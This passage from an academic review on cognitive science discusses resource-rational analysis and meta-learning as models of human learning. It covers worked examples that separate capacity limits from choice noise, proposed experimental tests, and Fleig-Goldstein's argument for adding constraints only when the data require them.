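The modeller may also be mistaken about the goal. In the insect example, the biologist already knows to predict the next specimen's length. Prat and Lamm (2024), in *The hard problem of meta-learning is what-to-learn*, argue that real learners must first discover what is worth learning. A sparrow that learns to associate the colour of sand with food was never told to attend to colour. Prat and Lamm also argue that people may depart from Bayesian predictions for reasons unrelated to limited resources, because natural selection favours behaviour that succeeds in the long run, whatever its immediate outcome. For instance, someone who keeps checking an inferior slot machine may have a habit that is useful when payoffs change.

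This kind of explanation can easily become another just-so story. To avoid that, a researcher would have to state the long-run benefit and predict where the habit should be weaker, such as among people whose surroundings rarely change. Still, Prat and Lamm are right that a departure from the optimum isn't automatically evidence of a limit.

### Whether a better learner exists

A trained network may not be the best one for its size, because training sometimes fails. Binz and colleagues suggest checking a network against other approximate methods or hand-written models when the exact optimum is unknown, but they consider the problem unsolved. Davis argues more generally that modellers often search too narrow a class of learners. They usually define a problem, derive its Bayesian solution, and then look for the best way to approximate that solution, most often by sampling. But some problems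 are too hard even to approximate, and a heuristic that isn't Bayesian can sometimes do better with the same resources. A mind that can run one sampling algorithm could use the same machinery to run several others, or even to do exact inference.

The best choice depends on the details of the problem, as a small example adapted from Davis shows. Someone tosses a fair coin, then rolls a three-sided die after heads or a six-sided die after tails, and says only that the roll was a 1. An exact learner can list all nine combinations of toss and roll and find that the probability of heads is 2/3. A learner that uses *rejection sampling* simulates the toss and roll repeatedly, and records the toss only when the roll is a 1. One attempt in four gives a 1, so each usable sample takes four attempts on average.

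| Version of the problem | Combinations to list | Attempts per usable sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 9 | 4 |
| Ten more coins that do not affect the die | 9,216 | 4 |
| Loaded dice that show a 1 once in 1,000 rolls | 9 | 1,000 |

A modeller who considered only sampling would badly overestimate the effort needed to solve the loaded dice problem, and might describe someone who did poorly on it as making the best use of limited resources.

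Davis's main proposal is to optimise how the mind represents a problem together with the algorithm that works on it. Suppose we want to predict a shopper's next step. We could memorise the shopper's usual route, which makes prediction easy in the shop but is useless at an airport. Or we could represent the shopper's goals, such as a recipe and the ingredients it requires. This takes more computation, but knowing that someone likes hamburgers helps us predict what they will do in both places. Davis complains that research on bounded rationality has concentrated on computing time and given less attention to how much memory a representation takes up, how much data it takes to learn, and how well it carries over to new situations.

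Meta-learning avoids part of this criticism. The modeller doesn't have to specify that a recurrent network approximates Bayes' theorem by sampling, because training determines both what its hidden units retain and how it uses them. A penalty on description length also accounts for some of the memory that Davis says other models leave out. But the modeller still chooses the inputs and outputs, which can matter as much as the limit, as they did in the task with the wheel and urns. Ong, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Probabilistic programming versus meta-learning as models of cognition* that people can revise whole theories of how the world works, whereas meta-learning fits a learner to its past tasks in advance. If so, the best meta-learned network may not be the best learner available to a person.

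### Why capacity can look like choice noise

Even a well-chosen cost may be unnecessary to explain the data. Suppose a person compares two options on one feature. In the probit choice rule, the probability of choosing A is

Φ(w × x / σ),

where x is A's advantage on the feature, w is the weight the person gives to that feature, and σ is the standard deviation of the choice noise. If all three are 1, the probability is Φ(1), or 0.84. A limit on capacity that halves the weight lowers it to Φ(0.5), or 0.69. Doubling the noise gives exactly the same result. More data of this kind would not help, since the choices depend only on the ratio of w to σ. A modeller who holds σ fixed will therefore attribute the change to capacity, and one who holds w fixed will attribute it to noise.

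A second feature makes some limits easier to recognise. Suppose an unlimited learner gives the first feature a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.5. The table shows the probability of choosing A in three comparisons.

| Learner | A leads by 1 on the first feature | A leads by 2 on the second feature | A leads by 1 on the first and trails by 3 on the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
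| Noise doubled | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Both weights halved | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Second feature dropped | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

Noise of this kind can bring a preference closer to 50%, but it cannot turn a preference for B into a preference for A, the reversal that appears in the last column when the learner drops the second feature. Consistently choosing the worse option is therefore stronger evidence of limited capacity than lower accuracy alone. The single-feature choices in the experiments with aliens and the preference for high-risk decks in the Iowa task are both evidence of this stronger kind. A reversal still does not prove that capacity is limited, because a learner with unlimited capacity would also ignore the second feature if it had good reason to think that feature irrelevant.

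Choices cannot distinguish halved weights from doubled noise, but a researcher could tell them apart by asking people to estimate numerically how much better A will perform. In the first comparison, someone with a halved weight would estimate an advantage of 0.5 on average. Someone with ordinary weights and more noise would still average 1, though their answers might be more scattered.

### Tests with a fixed penalty, a memory load or a deadline

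Unlike choice noise, a resource-rational model also predicts when a limited learner should use more information. Suppose that storing the weight of the second feature takes 3 nats and that the penalty weight β is 0.01. The weight is worth storing only if it lowers the expected log loss on a task by more than 0.03 nats. If it lowers the loss by 0.002 nats per trial, the total reduction is 0.02 nats in a task of 10 trials, which is too little, and 0.10 nats in a task of 50 trials, which is enough.

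A researcher could give one group extensive practice with short tasks and another extensive practice with long ones. They could then estimate β and the noise from the first group and use the same values to predict the second group's choices. The first ten trials of a task would be the most informative, because both groups would have had the same amount of feedback. The limited model predicts that only the group used to long tasks will rely on the second feature in these trials. If people differed from an unlimited learner only in choice noise, both groups would rely on it.

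The study of aliens is partly such a test. With a single value of β, the networks predicted which rule people would generally use in each environment. This is stronger support than the fit in any one experiment. But when the researchers compared models of individual choices, they estimated β again for each person, so they did not test whether a value from one environment predicts choices in another.

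Memory load and time pressure change a person's resources more directly. If people drop the second feature because weighing two features takes too much working memory, more of them should drop it when they also have to remember a list of digits. If they drop it because their stored algorithm has no room for it, neither the digits nor unlimited time to choose should make a difference. Both manipulations could also make people careless, so the researcher should include choices like the last comparison in the table, where carelessness and a dropped feature have different effects. Lieder's experiments on anchoring could separate a change in strategy from noise, because a higher penalty for time moved estimates toward the anchor, whereas noise alone would only have scattered them.

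Development may offer another way to separate storage from computation. Several studies have found that young children can know a rule but fail to follow it. Nussenbaum and Hartley suggest that the rules a child can acquire may depend on algorithmic complexity, while using them depends on working memory and control, and therefore on computational complexity. A network with enough weights but too few hidden units might reproduce this pattern. Removing hidden units also removes weights, so the modeller would have to compensate for the lost storage.

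### Finding out what a network has learned

To test any of these explanations, a modeller has to know what the limit did to the network. This is hard to find out because training never produces a formula that a researcher can examine, which Binz and colleagues consider perhaps the greatest weakness of meta-learning. The formula for insect lengths, by contrast, shows that the prior carries as much weight as 4/9 of a measurement. If lengths within a species had a standard deviation of 4 cm instead of 2 cm, the prior would carry as much weight as 16/9 measurements, so people who know that a species varies this much should stay closer to the typical length. To get the same prediction from a network, a researcher would have to generate new tasks and train it again, and would still not know the reason for the result.

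One remedy is to make part of the network readable. For example, the network for aliens outputs feature weights, from which researchers can read its current strategy. They can't read from the weights how the network arrived at them from feedback, which is the learning algorithm that the penalty is supposed to limit. Researchers can also run psychological experiments on the network, as they would on a person. In *Meta-learning goes hand-in-hand with metacognition*, Fields and Glazebrook (2024) think this may be the most productive approach for human-like systems. They also suggest looking for meta-learning in much simpler living systems, whose chemistry researchers can manipulate.

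McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Meta-learning as a bridge between neural networks and symbolic Bayesian models*, describe a way to control what a network learns. The modeller writes down a Bayesian model and draws the training tasks from its prior, which gives the network a known set of expectations. In their earlier work, a network trained on patterns from a symbolic grammar could then learn new patterns from a few examples, where networks ordinarily need far more. This would help with the problem of capacity and expectations, because the modeller could keep the expectations the same while varying the capacity. But the prior again has to come from the modeller, so the method can't learn from tasks that nobody can describe with a formula.

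Other commentators prefer models that are explicit from the start. Ong and colleagues use probabilistic programs, which are models written as code with random steps, and see having to specify the inference problem as an advantage. Penacchio and Clemente (2024), in *Meta-learning in active inference*, recommend active inference, a theory in which an agent continually revises a model of its environment to avoid surprises. They argue that every part of such a model is interpretable and corresponds to something in the brain. Explicit models make it easier to see which cost and which tasks the modeller has assumed, though those assumptions can still be wrong.

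### Starting from the optimum and adding limits

In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that a researcher should assume as few limits as possible and add one only when the data require it. The opposite approach is to drop the assumption of optimality and simply describe how people fall short, which might seem better because an analysis that assumes optimality can go wrong in so many ways.

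The argument is that researchers who start by assuming people are ideally rational will find out if they are wrong, because a hard enough task will eventually reveal it. Researchers who start by denying ideal rationality might never find out if they are wrong, because no number of correct answers can rule out a mistake on the next, harder task.

Fleig-Goldstein extends this to a series of hypotheses, each of which adds one constraint to those before it.

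| Constraint added | What the person does |
| --- | --- |
| Cannot observe everything | Exact Bayesian inference |
| Has finite memory | The best approximation that fits in memory |
| Has limited energy for drawing samples | The best approximation within both limits |
| Draws fewer samples than this energy allows | A worse approximation |

The hypothesis that people have exactly the first two constraints combines the claim that they have at least these two with the claim that they have no others. If the first claim is true, it will eventually be confirmed, because a complicated enough problem will exceed people's memory. If people do have another constraint, they will eventually do worse than their memory allows, which will refute the second claim. Similarly, precise enough measurements of a curved relationship will eventually rule out a straight line, but no measurements of a straight one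 can rule out a very slight curve.

A researcher who always accepts the shortest list of constraints consistent with the data will eventually reach the right list and never leave it. A researcher who adds constraints before the data require them has no such guarantee. Suppose people have the first three constraints, and a researcher guesses this before there is any evidence for the third, a limit on samples. If many experiments then show no sign of that limit, the researcher must either drop a correct hypothesis and later return to it, or never drop such hypotheses. The second policy would never find the truth if the extra constraint did not exist.

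The guarantee is weaker in practice. In Fleig-Goldstein's example, a single probability judgment that departs from Bayes' theorem refutes ideal rationality. But once a model includes choice noise, every choice is possible, and the researcher can reject the ideal learner only by deciding how much noise is plausible. The argument also takes the task and environment as given, so the guarantee does not cover cases where the researcher is wrong about what people expect.

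It also requires that collecting one piece of evidence never prevents a researcher from collecting another. Experiments on learning violate this requirement for any individual, since someone who has learned a task can't go back to not knowing it. Fleig-Goldstein's solution is to study features that people share and to test new participants in each condition, as in the comparison between practice with short and long tasks.

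Fleig-Goldstein's ordering does not help a researcher choose between kinds of limit. A person with limits on both memory and energy is more constrained than a person with only one, but neither single limit comes before the other. The same applies to storage and computation. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that behaviour may not identify the internal cause of a limit. He argues that a reliable external description, such as the finding that people can recall lists up to a certain length, is enough. By this standard, researchers could establish the conditions under which people stop using a second feature without knowing whether they lack the bits to store its weight or the working memory to use it.

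This defence of the method is compatible with the view of Lieder and Griffiths's critics, who objected only to treating the method's assumption as a discovery. Fleig-Goldstein makes the assumption impossible to refute by counting anything that impairs performance as a constraint, so that everyone counts as doing the best they can given their constraints. In the last row of the table, for example, a person has the energy for ten samples but draws only two. That would ordinarily count as wasting a resource, but under this definition the waste is itself a constraint. The method can therefore help researchers discover people's limits, but it cannot show that people use their resources well.
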